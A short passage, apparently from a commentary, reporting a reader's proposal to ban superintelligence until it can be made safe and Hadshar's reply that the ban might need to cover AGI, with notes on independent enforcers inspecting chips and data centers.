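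A reader of Hadshar's announcement proposed avoiding the choice by banning superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that less powerful AI might be enough to concentrate power dangerously, so a ban might have to cover AGI and begin quite soon. An effective ban would reduce both risks for as long as it lasted. But like any treaty that countries could not freely leave, it would need enforcers. Its designers would have to keep the enforcers out of any single government's control and limit them to inspecting chips and data centers.
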